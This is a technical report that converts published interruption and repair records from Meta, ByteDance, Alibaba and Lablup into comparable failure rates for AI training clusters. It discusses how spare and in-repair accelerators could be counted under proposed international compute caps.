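# Hardware failure rates and spare-pool sizing in large AI training clusters

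## What spare accelerators are for and why an agreement would count them

An accelerator is a chip for AI computation, such as an NVIDIA graphics processing unit (GPU) or a Google tensor processing unit (TPU). Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of accelerators, sometimes more than 100,000. At that size, some hardware fails every day, so operators own more accelerators than their training jobs use. Some of the extras are kept ready as replacements, and others are out of service for testing or repair.

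Researchers in AI governance have proposed international agreements that would limit how much of this hardware a country may hold or how the country may use it. Anyone drafting a limit has to decide how to treat spare accelerators, because a spare that can replace a failed accelerator can also do useful work elsewhere.

### From chip to cluster

A cluster is usually built from servers, also called nodes, hosts or machines. Each server most often holds eight accelerators, along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a technical report from a company that makes software for managing GPU clusters, describes a cluster of 63 such servers with 504 GPUs. The GPUs inside each server exchange data at 1.8 terabytes per second over NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection. Traffic between servers runs over a slower network, through eight ports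 of 400 gigabits per second on each server.

In many clusters, the rack that holds the servers only supplies space, power and a network switch, but in a rack-scale system the whole rack is one computing unit. NVIDIA's *Hardware* page for the DGX GB200 lists 18 removable compute trays per rack, each with four GPUs, and copper connections at the back that join all 72 GPUs over NVLink. A technician can remove one tray, but that leaves the NVLink group incomplete, with 68 GPUs.

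Many racks on one network make a cluster. Meta trains on a cluster of over 100,000 GPUs that spans several neighbouring buildings, which its engineers describe in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

### Why one failure stops the whole job

A large model and its training data are far too big for one accelerator, so engineers divide both among thousands. In each training step, every accelerator works through its share, exchanges results with the others, and then updates its part of the model. A normal step in Meta's 100,000-GPU setting takes about 20 seconds. In this method, called synchronous training, no accelerator can start the next step until the others' results have arrived, so if one drops out, the rest wait.

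When a GPU fails, the others usually cannot carry on without it. Salpekar and colleagues explain that the communication software normally needs a complete list of members at the start, so after a failure every machine has to rebuild its connections. A slow GPU also holds up the run, so operators sometimes remove servers that have not broken.

A checkpoint is a copy of the training job's state, which the job writes to storage at intervals. After a failure, every machine loads the latest checkpoint and the job repeats the work it had done since then.

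An interruption is any event that stops the job in this way, whether or not hardware is broken. Interruptions are routine. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 405B model.

The job needs its full number of accelerators to restart, and spares replace the ones that failed. Salpekar and colleagues compare two ways to get a replacement. The operator can return every GPU to the company's internal cloud and request a new allocation, which can take up to five minutes while the whole cluster waits, or it can reserve a few GPUs as standbys and swap one in. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), a simulator of cluster failures, gives the example of a job that needs 4,096 servers and starts with 16 extra, so it can lose up to 16 before the scheduler has to choose machines again. If no spare of any kind is left, the job stalls until a server comes back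 from repair.

### What happens to a failed server

When a GPU reports an error, the operator first has to decide whether its server needs to leave the cluster. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPU clusters, divides faults into two groups in its *State transitions*. A GPU that needs a reset, or an operating system that has locked up, calls for a reboot, and the server stays in the customer's cluster. Other faults call for investigation, and only these lead to a removal, in which the server leaves service for testing, repair or replacement.

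Software usually tries to repair a removed server before a technician does. In the sequence Facebook (2020) described for its ordinary data-center servers, one program tries a standard fix, a second tries deeper ones such as new firmware or a fresh system installation, and a technician receives a ticket only after that. Facebook could also cap the number of servers under repair at once to protect capacity. The size of a repair queue therefore depends on the operator's choices as well as on how often servers fail.

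Manual repair takes longer, and much of it is diagnosis. In *RMA Process*, a 2023 guide to returning GPU cards, NVIDIA asks customers to check the power cables, reseat the card, try a known good card in its place, and move the suspect card to another machine to see whether the fault follows it. A card that passes NVIDIA's field diagnostic is probably sound, and the problem may be in the software. Similarly, Lablup notes that operators exclude whole servers because of confirmed defects or poor performance, and sometimes as a precaution, so an exclusion does not prove that anything is broken.

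If the fault is in the hardware, the operator may return the part to the manufacturer through a process called return merchandise authorization (RMA). NVIDIA starts an RMA only after its support engineer confirms the need. For some returns, NVIDIA ships the replacement first and gives the customer 10 days from its arrival to send back the old unit, so the customer can have both units during that time.

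According to CoreWeave's *Day 1* documentation, a repaired server goes through a firmware upgrade of one to two hours, a period of observation and a 24-hour stress test before it rejoins the pool of machines ready for delivery. CoreWeave puts the full sequence at roughly 48 hours. Some repairs fail without anyone noticing, and the same server breaks down again. Pattabiraman and colleagues describe operators keeping a score of each server's failures and retiring servers whose scores pass a threshold, at the risk of retiring some good ones.

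An operator can retire a server and keep its accelerators. For example, it could take eight GPUs out of a server with a bad circuit board and install them elsewhere. An accelerator counts as a permanent loss here only when it is scrapped and never returns to service.

### Spares, units in repair and losses

An accelerator outside the training job can therefore be in one of four conditions, which differ most in how soon it could compute again.

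| Category | Condition | Time until it can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hot spare | Installed, powered and healthy | Minutes |
| Cold spare | In storage, presumed healthy | As long as installation and testing take |
| Unit in repair | Uncertain until tests finish | Hours, days or longer |
| Permanent loss | Scrapped | Never |

The spare pool consists of the hot and cold spares. Units in repair are counted separately, although machines constantly move between the pool and repair.

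A hot spare is physically the same as a working accelerator. Lablup's cluster has 63 servers of the same model, each with the same eight GPUs; 60 are for training and three are spares. CoreWeave's ready pool likewise consists of machines that have passed every test and are waiting for a customer. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, determines which servers are spares, and an operator can swap a spare with a working server in minutes.

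Spare servers may also run other work. Pattabiraman and colleagues describe two groups of extra servers. Those closest to the training job sit powered on and unused because they must take over at short notice. Servers in the second group run other jobs, which the operator interrupts when the training job needs the machines. This makes economic sense for the owner, but a machine listed as "spare" in an inventory may be busy around the clock.

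### Failure rate, time between failures and repair time

Three quantities determine how many machines are missing at any moment. The failure rate is the number of events per 1,000 servers per day, or per accelerator per year. To interpret it, one needs to know whether the events are interruptions, removals or permanent losses, which are very different. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is operating time divided by the number of failures. Repair time is the average time from removal to return to service, including waiting and shipping.

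Take a cluster that keeps 1,000 servers at work, with two removals a day and an average repair time of three days. The number absent is the rate of departure multiplied by the length of the absence:

2 removals per day × 3 days = 6 servers absent, on average.

The failure rate, counting removals, is two per 1,000 servers per day. The MTBF of one server is therefore 1,000 server-days divided by two, or 500 days, while the MTBF of the 1,000-server cluster is half a day. Writers use the same abbreviation for both figures. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* uses a third measure, mean time between interruption, which counts every interruption to a customer's work that Google's systems can observe. This is generally shorter than the time between hardware removals, so anyone who used it to size a spare pool would buy too many parts.

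An average repair time can also obscure the difference between short and long repairs. Suppose that nine in ten removed servers return after one day, and that the tenth goes back to the manufacturer and returns after 21 days. The average is still three days and the number absent is still six, but the long repairs account for 4.2 of those six servers and the short ones for 1.8. Shipping and warranty terms therefore matter more than the small share of faults that require a return to the manufacturer would suggest.

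Six absent servers contain 48 accelerators. If one faulty GPU caused each removal, 42 of the 48 still work and are out of service only because they share a server with a faulty one. Six is an average, so more servers will be absent on some days, and a pool of exactly six spare servers would often run short.

### The difficulty for an agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes a simple limit called a compute cap, which is a ceiling on the combined computing power of the AI clusters that someone owns. Inspectors would need a declaration of what each party has and assurance that it omits no large cluster. Because the cap does not depend on how chips are used, inspectors would not need to know what the chips are doing, and an idle chip would count as much as a busy one.

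Under such a cap, set at 1,000 servers with no provision for maintenance, the owner of the cluster above could train on only 984 if six servers were in repair and ten were hot spares. That 1.6 percent loss is tolerable, but it grows with repair time, so it would be largest for a party with old hardware or slow access to the manufacturer. An ordinary warranty exchange could even put a party in breach, because the replacement and the broken unit would both be on its premises for a few days.

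*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require parties to count broken, defective and surplus chips as functional until an international body certifies their destruction. This rule would prevent the easiest evasion, declaring working chips dead. The draft limits the scale of training but not the total number of chips. It also requires monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing performance of a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. Three spare eight-GPU H100 servers in one building would exceed that threshold.

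The same draft would require approval and 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips. This would delay repairs that involve the manufacturer, even though the rule isn't about repair. In the example, one removal in ten involves the manufacturer, so adding 14 days to each of those cases would raise the average number of absent servers from 6 to 8.8.

The alternative is to leave spares and repairs outside the cap, but that exemption could be large. At 5 percent of a stock of one million accelerators, it would cover 50,000, about three times the number of GPUs Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. If genuine failures justify only a fraction of that, the rest is a hidden reserve, meaning declared spares or repairs that exceed maintenance needs and are available for undeclared computing. An exemption also makes a compute cap much less attractive to inspectors. A hot spare differs from a working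 accelerator only in what it is doing, so someone would have to check how the accelerators are being used.

Restricting where chips can be kept would partly solve this problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches an agreement that would allow the most capable AI chips only in production facilities, data centers, storage sites and elimination sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. Cold spares fit the storage category, but hot spares don't because they have to sit in the data center next to the machines they might replace. The list also has no separate place for repair.

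Negotiators could also give spares and units in repair their own sub-limit within the overall limit, much as earlier arms agreements separated deployed from non-deployed missiles. They would then have to decide how high to set it.

No treaty limiting AI chips is in force. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that their presidents agreed in November that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither government has explained how that would work. Neither step limits hardware, and Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. It is still unclear how negotiators could write an allowance that covers real failures and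 little else, and the evidence for that has to come from the operators' own failure records.

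## Converting Meta's interruption records into failure rates

Meta has published interruption counts for two large training runs, an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, and failure rates for two research clusters. These records cover clusters of different sizes over different periods. To compare them, one converts each count into events per 1,000 servers per day, with eight GPUs to a server:

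servers = GPUs ÷ 8

server-days = servers × days of operation

rate = events ÷ server-days × 1,000

The calculation assumes that every server ran for the whole period. The rate can also be used to predict how often a cluster of another size will stop, assuming that interruptions increase in proportion to the number of servers. This assumption may not hold for very large clusters.

### Llama 3: 16,384 GPUs for 54 days

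*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) covers 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs, during which the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for work such as firmware upgrades and dataset changes, and the other 419 were unexpected.

16,384 ÷ 8 = 2,048 servers

2,048 × 54 = 110,592 server-days

419 ÷ 110,592 × 1,000 = 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers per day

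Meta's cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about eight a day or one every 3.1 hours. That is 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 server-days, and including planned stops would raise the rate to 4.2. If the failures were independent, chance alone would move the result by roughly 10 percent in either direction.

The definition of a hardware failure affects the failure rate more than chance does. Meta attributes about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which gives a rate of 3.0. That share includes unplanned maintenance on individual servers and silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. A later Meta post on hardware reliability (2025) puts the hardware share for Llama 3 at just over 66 percent. *Resilient AI*, a slide deck by Rabinovitsj, a Meta vice president of engineering, gives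 55.4 percent without tying it to a particular run. Applying those two shares to the same overall interruption rate of 3.8 gives hardware rates of 2.5 and 2.1. An operator could therefore raise its declared failure rate by about 40 percent by choosing the widest of the three definitions instead of the narrowest.

The GPU-related categories in Meta's table total 268 interruptions, which can also be expressed as a rate per GPU per year. Faulty GPUs account for 148, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory next to the processor, accounts for 72. Another 19 involved the smaller memory on the chip itself (SRAM), 17 involved the GPU's system processor, six involved silent data corruption, and six involved the thermal interface or sensors.

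16,384 × 54 = 884,736 GPU-days

268 ÷ 884,736 × 365 = 0.11

Meta's interruption records work out to about 11 GPU-attributed interruptions per 100 GPUs per year. Meta's text gives the GPU share of interruptions as 58.7 percent, which would mean 246 interruptions and a rate closer to 10.

The two results differ because one percentage in the table is wrong. The table lists the 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1 percent of 419, which would be 126, but they are 35.3 percent. The counts are probably right, since they add up to 419, while the printed percentages add up to only 94.9. The 58.7 percent is the sum of the GPU percentages, so it is also too low, and the correct share is 64 percent. The mistake hardly matters for sizing a spare pool, because it changes the annual GPU figure by less than one per 100 GPUs and does not change the overall rate of 3.8.

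### The later run on about 32,000 GPUs

For a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, about 40 percent below the Llama 3 rate. They also list 678 unexpected interruptions by cause. If the 2.3 figure is based on the same interruptions, the record covers about 295,000 server-days, or 72 to 74 days of training. Dividing the count for each cause by 295 then gives interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which can be compared with the Llama 3 rates.

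| Cause | Llama 3: count | Llama 3: rate | 32,000 GPUs: count | 32,000 GPUs: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 1.34 | 50 | 0.17 |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 0.65 | 155 | 0.53 |
| GPU on-chip memory | 19 | 0.17 | 8 | 0.03 |
| GPU system processor | 17 | 0.15 | not listed | – |
| Silent data corruption, numerical errors | 6 | 0.05 | 37 | 0.13 |
| GPU thermal interface and sensors | 6 | 0.05 | 1 | <0.01 |
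| PCIe devices | not listed | – | 122 | 0.41 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 0.32 | 36 | 0.12 |
| Solid-state drives | 3 | 0.03 | 30 | 0.10 |
| Host maintenance | 32 | 0.29 | 42 | 0.14 |
| Communication timeouts | 7 | 0.06 | 61 | 0.21 |
| Software bugs | 54 | 0.49 | 48 | 0.16 |
| Kernel faults and system reboots | not listed | – | 77 | 0.26 |
| Other or unknown | 20 | 0.18 | 11 | 0.04 |
| **Total** | **419** | **3.79** | **678** | **2.30** |

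The rate of interruptions from faulty GPUs fell the most, by almost 90 percent. Software bugs and network faults fell by more than half. The HBM rate per server fell by only about a fifth, so HBM became the most common cause and its share of all interruptions rose from 17.2 to 22.9 percent.

Several other rates rose. Faults in PCIe, which connects a server's main processor to its GPUs, drives and network cards, went from negligible to the second most common cause. Communication timeouts more than tripled. Solid-state drives failed more often, partly because of a firmware bug that left them unable to write. Data corruption and numerical errors more than doubled, though all 37 cases came from seven servers.

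Some of the improvement in GPUs may come from a change in how faults were labeled. Salpekar and colleagues explain that some of the PCIe faults were in GPUs that reported uncorrectable errors or failed parity checks, and an engineer could have recorded such a fault as a faulty GPU in the earlier run. Counting only the categories that Meta assigned to GPUs in the Llama 3 table gives 3.9 interruptions per 100 GPUs per year. Adding every PCIe fault, which certainly overcounts, gives 5.8. Even that is about half the Llama 3 figure, so most of the improvement looks real.

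The drop in GPU faults may not mean that fewer servers went to repair. Salpekar and colleagues credit the drop to earlier work on specific problems and to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". An operator that removes suspect servers early will have fewer interruptions, but it may take as many servers out of service as before, or more.

Salpekar and colleagues also attribute 78 percent of interruptions to hardware, the same share as in Llama 3. That share would give a hardware rate of 1.8, but the rows that name a hardware component or data corruption add up to only 65 percent. The 78 percent must therefore include some of the less certain categories, such as host maintenance, reboots or timeouts.

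### One failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs

The same paper gives a much higher rate for a larger cluster. With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues write, a failure occurs every 18 minutes:

24 × 60 ÷ 18 = 80 failures per day

100,000 ÷ 8 = 12,500 servers

80 ÷ 12,500 × 1,000 = 6.4 failures per 1,000 servers per day

A larger cluster should have more failures in total, but size alone shouldn't raise the rate per 1,000 servers. At a rate of 2.3, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 50 minutes. The 18-minute figure implies a rate 2.8 times as high. It isn't clear whether that figure was measured, because the paper calls it an estimate in one place and production data in another.

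New hardware is one possible explanation. Meta (2025) describes emptying five data centers and building a cluster of 129,000 H100s within months. Salpekar and colleagues tested their training method on 98,000 H100s in four buildings, possibly part of that cluster. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* notes that hardware often fails more in its first months because of manufacturing flaws and installation mistakes. Rabinovitsj's slides mention that Meta was an early adopter and "saw more early failures". Rates can also improve with experience. Meta reports that it cut its interruption rate roughly 50-fold as it learned to run jobs on thousands of GPUs. A new cluster could plausibly start at three times the rate of an established one.

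Network faults are a weaker explanation. A cluster spread over several buildings needs more switches and longer links, but network faults caused only 0.12 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in the 32,000-GPU run. They would have to be about 35 times as frequent to explain the whole gap. "Failure" may also cover more than the unexpected interruptions in the table above.

Alternatively, the figure could be a projection from older data. One of Meta's research clusters, described below, had 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 17.7 minutes, which rounds to 18. The match could be a coincidence, but if Meta based its estimate on that cluster, the figure adds no new evidence about very large clusters.

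The choice of rate greatly affects both training time and the number of spares needed. Salpekar and colleagues put recovery at this scale at up to 10 minutes. If each recovery took 10 minutes, a failure every 18 minutes would leave 44 percent of the time for training, and a failure every 50 minutes would leave 80 percent. They calculate the same 80 percent for their failure-tolerant method at the higher failure rate. The higher rate would also require nearly three times as many spares if the same share of failures led to removals. Until someone publishes a count from a full-length run at this size, 6.4 is better used as a high case, perhaps for a cluster's first months, than as the normal rate for large clusters.

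### Two research clusters with older GPUs

Meta also recorded failures on two research clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2, which use A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100. The record covers 11 months and more than 150 million GPU-hours, about seven times as many as the Llama 3 record. Many users shared these clusters, and most of their jobs were small. More than 40 percent of the training jobs on RSC-1 used a single GPU.

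Meta defined failures more narrowly for RSC-1 and RSC-2 than for Llama 3. It looked only at jobs on more than 128 GPUs, and counted a failure if the scheduler attributed it to a server or if it occurred close to the time of a serious hardware or system alarm. This usually excludes ordinary bugs in researchers' code, while the Llama 3 total includes software bugs. The rate was 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day on RSC-1 and 2.34 on RSC-2.

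The failure rates of two clusters with the same type of GPU and the same owner thus differed by a factor of 2.8. Meta suggests that heavier workloads on RSC-1 may be responsible. Staff there also replaced GPUs about three times as often as on RSC-2. This is the best evidence in Meta's records that interruption rates are related to the need for parts, although it compares only two clusters.

From the RSC-1 rate, Meta projected how long a job of a given size would run before a failure. For 16,384 GPUs:

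2,048 servers × 6.50 ÷ 1,000 = 13.3 failures per day, or one every 1.8 hours

A job on 131,072 GPUs is projected to run for 0.23 hours, or about 14 minutes, before a failure. At the RSC-2 rate, that job would run for 38 minutes and the smaller one for 5 hours.

The projection fits the measurements reasonably well for jobs of around 4,000 GPUs, where Meta observed a failure about every 10 hours and the rate implies one every 7. It fits less well for smaller jobs. Meta measured an average time to failure of 7.9 hours for 1,024-GPU jobs, but the rate implies 29 hours. One job of that size failed and restarted 35 times, which may have distorted the average. For single-server jobs, Meta measured 47.7 days, while the rate implies 154. Meta attributes the erratic results at small sizes to experimental use.

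The 30-day average on RSC-1 also varied over time, from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023. In the summer of 2024, faulty network links on a few servers raised the rate on both clusters. An annual average would hide these months, when an operator most needs spares.

Better monitoring sometimes raised the recorded failure rate as well. When Meta added a check for problems with access to the file system, those problems became a leading cause of recorded failures, though many had probably been happening before. This complicates any agreement that bases its spares allowance on declared failure rates, because an operator with thorough checks would report more failures than a careless one with identical hardware, and could easily justify more spares by adding a check.

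### The records in common units

A small record from outside Meta gives a rate in the same range. Lablup counted 17 failures in 55 days on its 63 servers, which have newer B200 GPUs. That is 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day, but with so few events the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8.

The last two columns of this table apply each rate to clusters of the same two sizes.

| Record | Events counted | Events per 1,000 servers per day | Time between events, 16,384 GPUs | Time between events, 100,000 GPUs |
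|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, H100 | All unexpected interruptions | 3.8 | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Llama 3, H100 | Hardware, confirmed or suspected | 3.0 | 4.0 hours | 39 minutes |
| Run on about 32,000 GPUs | All unexpected interruptions | 2.3 | 5.1 hours | 50 minutes |
| Run on about 32,000 GPUs | Hardware-related interruptions | 1.8 | 6.5 hours | 64 minutes |
| 100,000-GPU estimate | "Failures", not defined further | 6.4 | 1.8 hours | 18 minutes |
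| RSC-1, A100 | Server and system failures in larger jobs | 6.5 | 1.8 hours | 18 minutes |
| RSC-2, A100 | Server and system failures in larger jobs | 2.3 | 5.0 hours | 49 minutes |
| Lablup, B200 | Failures on a 63-server cluster | 4.9 | 2.4 hours | 23 minutes |

For an established cluster, 2 to 4 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day is a reasonable working range, with 6 to 7 as a high case.

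Meta's figures are all counts of stopped or failed jobs, not dead chips. One faulty GPU can stop a job several times before anyone identifies it, and most of the kernel faults in the 32,000-GPU run went away after a reboot. During the 54 days of Llama 3 training, staff had to make a significant manual intervention only three times, because software handled the other interruptions.

Published estimates often miss this distinction. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* adds the 148 faulty GPUs and 72 memory faults from Llama 3 and arrives at an annual failure rate of about 9 percent, or 27 percent over three years. The arithmetic is right, but the result estimates how many GPUs wear out only if each interruption destroyed a different GPU, which Meta's count doesn't show. Epoch AI divides the total operating time by all 419 interruptions and concludes that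 an H100 fails about once every 50,000 hours. That figure suits Epoch AI's own calculation of how often a job has to restart, since software bugs also stop jobs. But it understates GPU reliability, because more than a third of those interruptions had causes outside the GPU.

The counts can also understate the amount of faulty hardware. Meta estimates that silent data corruption affects about one device in a thousand, and a defective chip may go unnoticed for a long time. Meta also tests servers during maintenance and just before a job starts. If a test finds a bad GPU and staff remove the server, the record shows no interruption, but the operator still needs a replacement.

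In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's use of AMD GPUs, Meta's engineers treat the rate of training failures, the time servers are unexpectedly unavailable, and the rate of hardware swaps as separate quantities.

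## Reading the ByteDance and Alibaba failure records

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, and Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, have also published failure data from large training clusters. Their numbers look very different from Meta's. ByteDance lists almost 20,000 errors of a single type in three months. Alibaba's *Evolution of Aegis* (Dong, Qian et al., 2025) reports that an H100 fails after about 200 days on average, while Meta's Llama 3 record implies nine to ten years. ByteDance's figures agree with Meta's once one separates hardware removals from everything else. Alibaba's are harder to reconcile, and one of them conflicts with Alibaba's own repair tickets.

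### ByteDance's 55,000 incidents

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, the software that detects faults and restarts training jobs on ByteDance's clusters. The paper lists 55,365 incidents over three months across all 778,135 language-model training jobs on the company's platform.

| Incident | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA error | 19,968 | 36.1% |
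| Manual restart to change code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |
| Processor (CPU) overload | 6,095 | 11.0% |
| Server out of main memory | 5,567 | 10.1% |
| Job hang | 5,506 | 9.9% |
| Insufficient disk space | 2,755 | 5.0% |
| InfiniBand network error | 1,599 | 2.9% |
| GPU memory error | 188 | 0.3% |
| GPU unavailable | 76 | 0.1% |
| Disk fault | 47 | 0.1% |
| All others | 3,982 | 7.2% |

CUDA is NVIDIA's software platform for running programs on GPUs. A CUDA error means only that some GPU operation failed, which can happen because of a broken chip or a bug in the training code. Wan and colleagues traced the causes of a smaller set of incidents, from one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. In 62 of these, a program tried to access memory it wasn't allowed to use, which is a common kind of CUDA error. User code caused 41 of the 62, and infrastructure, which includes storage and system software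 as well as GPUs, caused the other 21.

The two rows that clearly name GPU hardware, memory errors and unavailable GPUs, add up to 264, or one for every 76 CUDA errors. That probably undercounts GPU faults, because a failing GPU can also make a job hang or produce wrong numbers. In the one-month sample, infrastructure caused 21 of 26 hangs. The table shows only that the real number of GPU faults was likely well above 264 and far below the 19,968 CUDA errors.

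Other ByteDance data also show that hardware causes only some of the recorded problems. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes 41 percent of the maintenance tickets from a cluster with more than 1,000 GPUs to hardware, 13 percent to the building or environment, and 46 percent to software. Lablup reprints the failure categories from Minder, another ByteDance fault-detection system, for clusters of roughly 1,500 servers. GPUs that dropped out of their servers made up 2 percent of those failures.

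The three-month table doesn't give a failure rate, because Wan and colleagues don't state how many servers the 778,135 jobs used or for how long. The table's incidents occurred across the platform and are easy to confuse with those of a single 9,600-GPU job that also lasted three months. If all 44,184 failures that ByteRobust identified on the platform had happened in that job, it would have stopped every three minutes, but it spent up to 97 percent of its time on productive training.

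### Removals from two 9,600-GPU jobs

Wan and colleagues give enough detail to calculate an incident rate for two jobs, each on 9,600 GPUs of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. One job spent three months training a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every piece of text. The other spent one month training a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time. Wan and colleagues sort the incidents by how ByteRobust resolved them.

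| Resolution | Dense model, three months | Mixture of experts, one month |
|---|---|---|
| Removed servers after automatic checks | 128 | 71 |
| Removed a suspect group of servers | 15 | 9 |
| Changed the code on the same servers | 20 | 31 |
| Returned to an earlier version of the code | 12 | 14 |
| **Total** | **175** | **125** |

Only the first two rows took servers out of the job. They add up to 143 incidents for the dense model and 80 for the other. With eight GPUs to a server and 30 days to a month:

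9,600 ÷ 8 = 1,200 servers

143 ÷ (1,200 × 90) × 1,000 = 1.3 incidents with removals per 1,000 servers per day

80 ÷ (1,200 × 30) × 1,000 = 2.2

The rates for ByteDance's two jobs fall on either side of 1.8, the hardware-related rate for the 32,000-GPU Meta run that Salpekar and colleagues describe. This agreement is encouraging because the companies used different software and counted different things.

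The difference between the two jobs is probably real, since chance alone could move the dense model's rate by only about 16 percent and the mixture-of-experts model's by about 22 percent. Wan and colleagues explain that mixture-of-experts training needs more custom code, which leads to more restarts and more returns to earlier versions. They don't explain why it should also lead to more removals. One possibility is that faulty code sometimes looked like faulty hardware.

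The totals of 175 and 125 are less useful for comparison with Meta because they leave out jobs that ByteRobust simply restarted on the same servers. Across 19 large jobs, such restarts fixed 23 percent of failures. Those failures needed no spares, so leaving them out doesn't affect the size of the spare pool.

An earlier ByteDance run was probably in the same range. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that MegaScale, a system ByteDance described in 2024, recovered from failures more than 100 times during several weeks of training on over 10,000 GPUs. One hundred recoveries would be about 2.9 per 1,000 servers per day if the run lasted four weeks, or 1.4 if it lasted eight. The count includes recoveries of every kind, so it is more comparable to Meta's interruptions than to removals.

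### Removing healthy servers on purpose

An incident can take more than one server out of service. In one case at ByteDance, a training job hung while it was evaluating the model, with no error message identifying the cause. ByteRobust replaced six servers with standbys. Stress tests over the next several days found defective GPU cores in two of the six.

The software had chosen the six by comparing stack traces, which are records of what each process was doing at a given moment. In a healthy job, most servers are at the same point in the same operation. ByteRobust groups identical traces, treats the largest groups as healthy, and looks for what the remaining servers have in common. Often they belong to one pipeline, a chain of servers that each hold successive layers of the model. A stuck server stalls its neighbours in the chain, making their traces look abnormal too. The software can't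 identify which server failed first, so it removes the whole chain.

Keeping seven healthy servers in testing for three days wastes about 4,000 GPU-hours, but diagnosing a fault by hand can waste more. Wan and colleagues describe a hang that took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose manually. On a 9,600-GPU job, that delay would waste more than 14,400 GPU-hours.

A pipeline in a 9,600-GPU job typically has eight servers, of which one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues don't report the total number of servers removed, but it is possible to estimate it. Suppose that each of the 15 group removals in the dense job took eight servers and each of the other 128 incidents took one:

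128 + 15 × 8 = 248 servers

248 ÷ (1,200 × 90) × 1,000 = 2.3 servers removed per 1,000 per day

For the mixture-of-experts job, the same calculation gives 143 servers removed, or 4.0 per 1,000 per day. Group removals were about a tenth of the incidents that took servers out, but on this estimate they nearly doubled the number of servers removed. Roughly 40 percent of the removed servers would have been healthy.

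Alibaba also sometimes removes healthy servers. If the errors after a crash point to just two servers, its software isolates both without determining which is at fault. In the first version of the system, staff isolated all the servers in the job and tested them offline when every other method failed. Dong and colleagues report that about 23 percent of failures could not be diagnosed during operation until an upgrade in June 2024 brought that share close to zero.

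A faulty server can pass its tests. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 ByteDance GPUs that silently produced wrong results and found that standard tests miss over 60 percent of such devices. Some pass every general stress test and fail only on particular training data. A server with one of these GPUs may return to service and fail again, so a single bad chip can account for several removals.

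Operators can also remove a GPU before it fails. Sun and colleagues built a system for ByteDance that predicts certain GPU faults from temperature, power use and error counters. For one type of memory fault, 80 percent of its alerts were confirmed correct within two days. An operator that acted on every alert would prevent some interruptions but also send some working GPUs for inspection. An operator may therefore honestly give an inspector a long list of removed servers even if a large share of them have nothing wrong.

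### Alibaba's repair tickets

Dong and colleagues describe Aegis, the system that diagnoses faults in Alibaba's training cloud. They counted the repair tickets from one of its largest clusters over ten weeks and found 100 to 230 critical failures a week. They give the size of the cluster only to the nearest order of magnitude, as thousands of servers and tens of thousands of GPUs might be written in shorthand: O(1K) and O(10K). Taking this as 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers:

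1,250 × 7 = 8,750 server-days per week

100 ÷ 8,750 × 1,000 = 11 critical failures per 1,000 servers per day

230 ÷ 8,750 × 1,000 = 26

These rates are about three to eleven times those of Meta's two large training runs. A cluster larger than 10,000 GPUs could account for much of the difference. At 30,000 GPUs, the rates would range from 4 to 9, and the lowest would match Llama 3's. But the worst week would match Llama 3's rate only if the cluster had about 69,000 GPUs, which is too many to round to 10,000.

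A repair ticket also doesn't always mean that a job was interrupted. Alibaba's staff handle dozens of tickets for faulty network links every week, but most of these faults don't crash a job, because each server connects to two switches and can continue at reduced speed on one. Alibaba also tests servers just before handing them to a customer, and finds problems in 1 to 2 percent of them. As with Meta's tests before a job, staff can repair faults they catch at this stage without interrupting a job. In the month after Alibaba began these tests at scale, restarts in its own model-training team fell by 45 percent.

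Dong and colleagues' definition of "critical" explains only some of the gap with the Llama 3 run. It covers hardware failures, software failures that need intervention, such as a crashed driver, and severe slowdowns, such as those from overheating. It excludes minor memory errors that the hardware corrects by itself. GPU-related problems make up 45.6 percent of the failures. If that share applies to this cluster, it had 5 to 12 GPU-related failures per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 2.4 GPU-attributed interruptions in the Llama 3 run.

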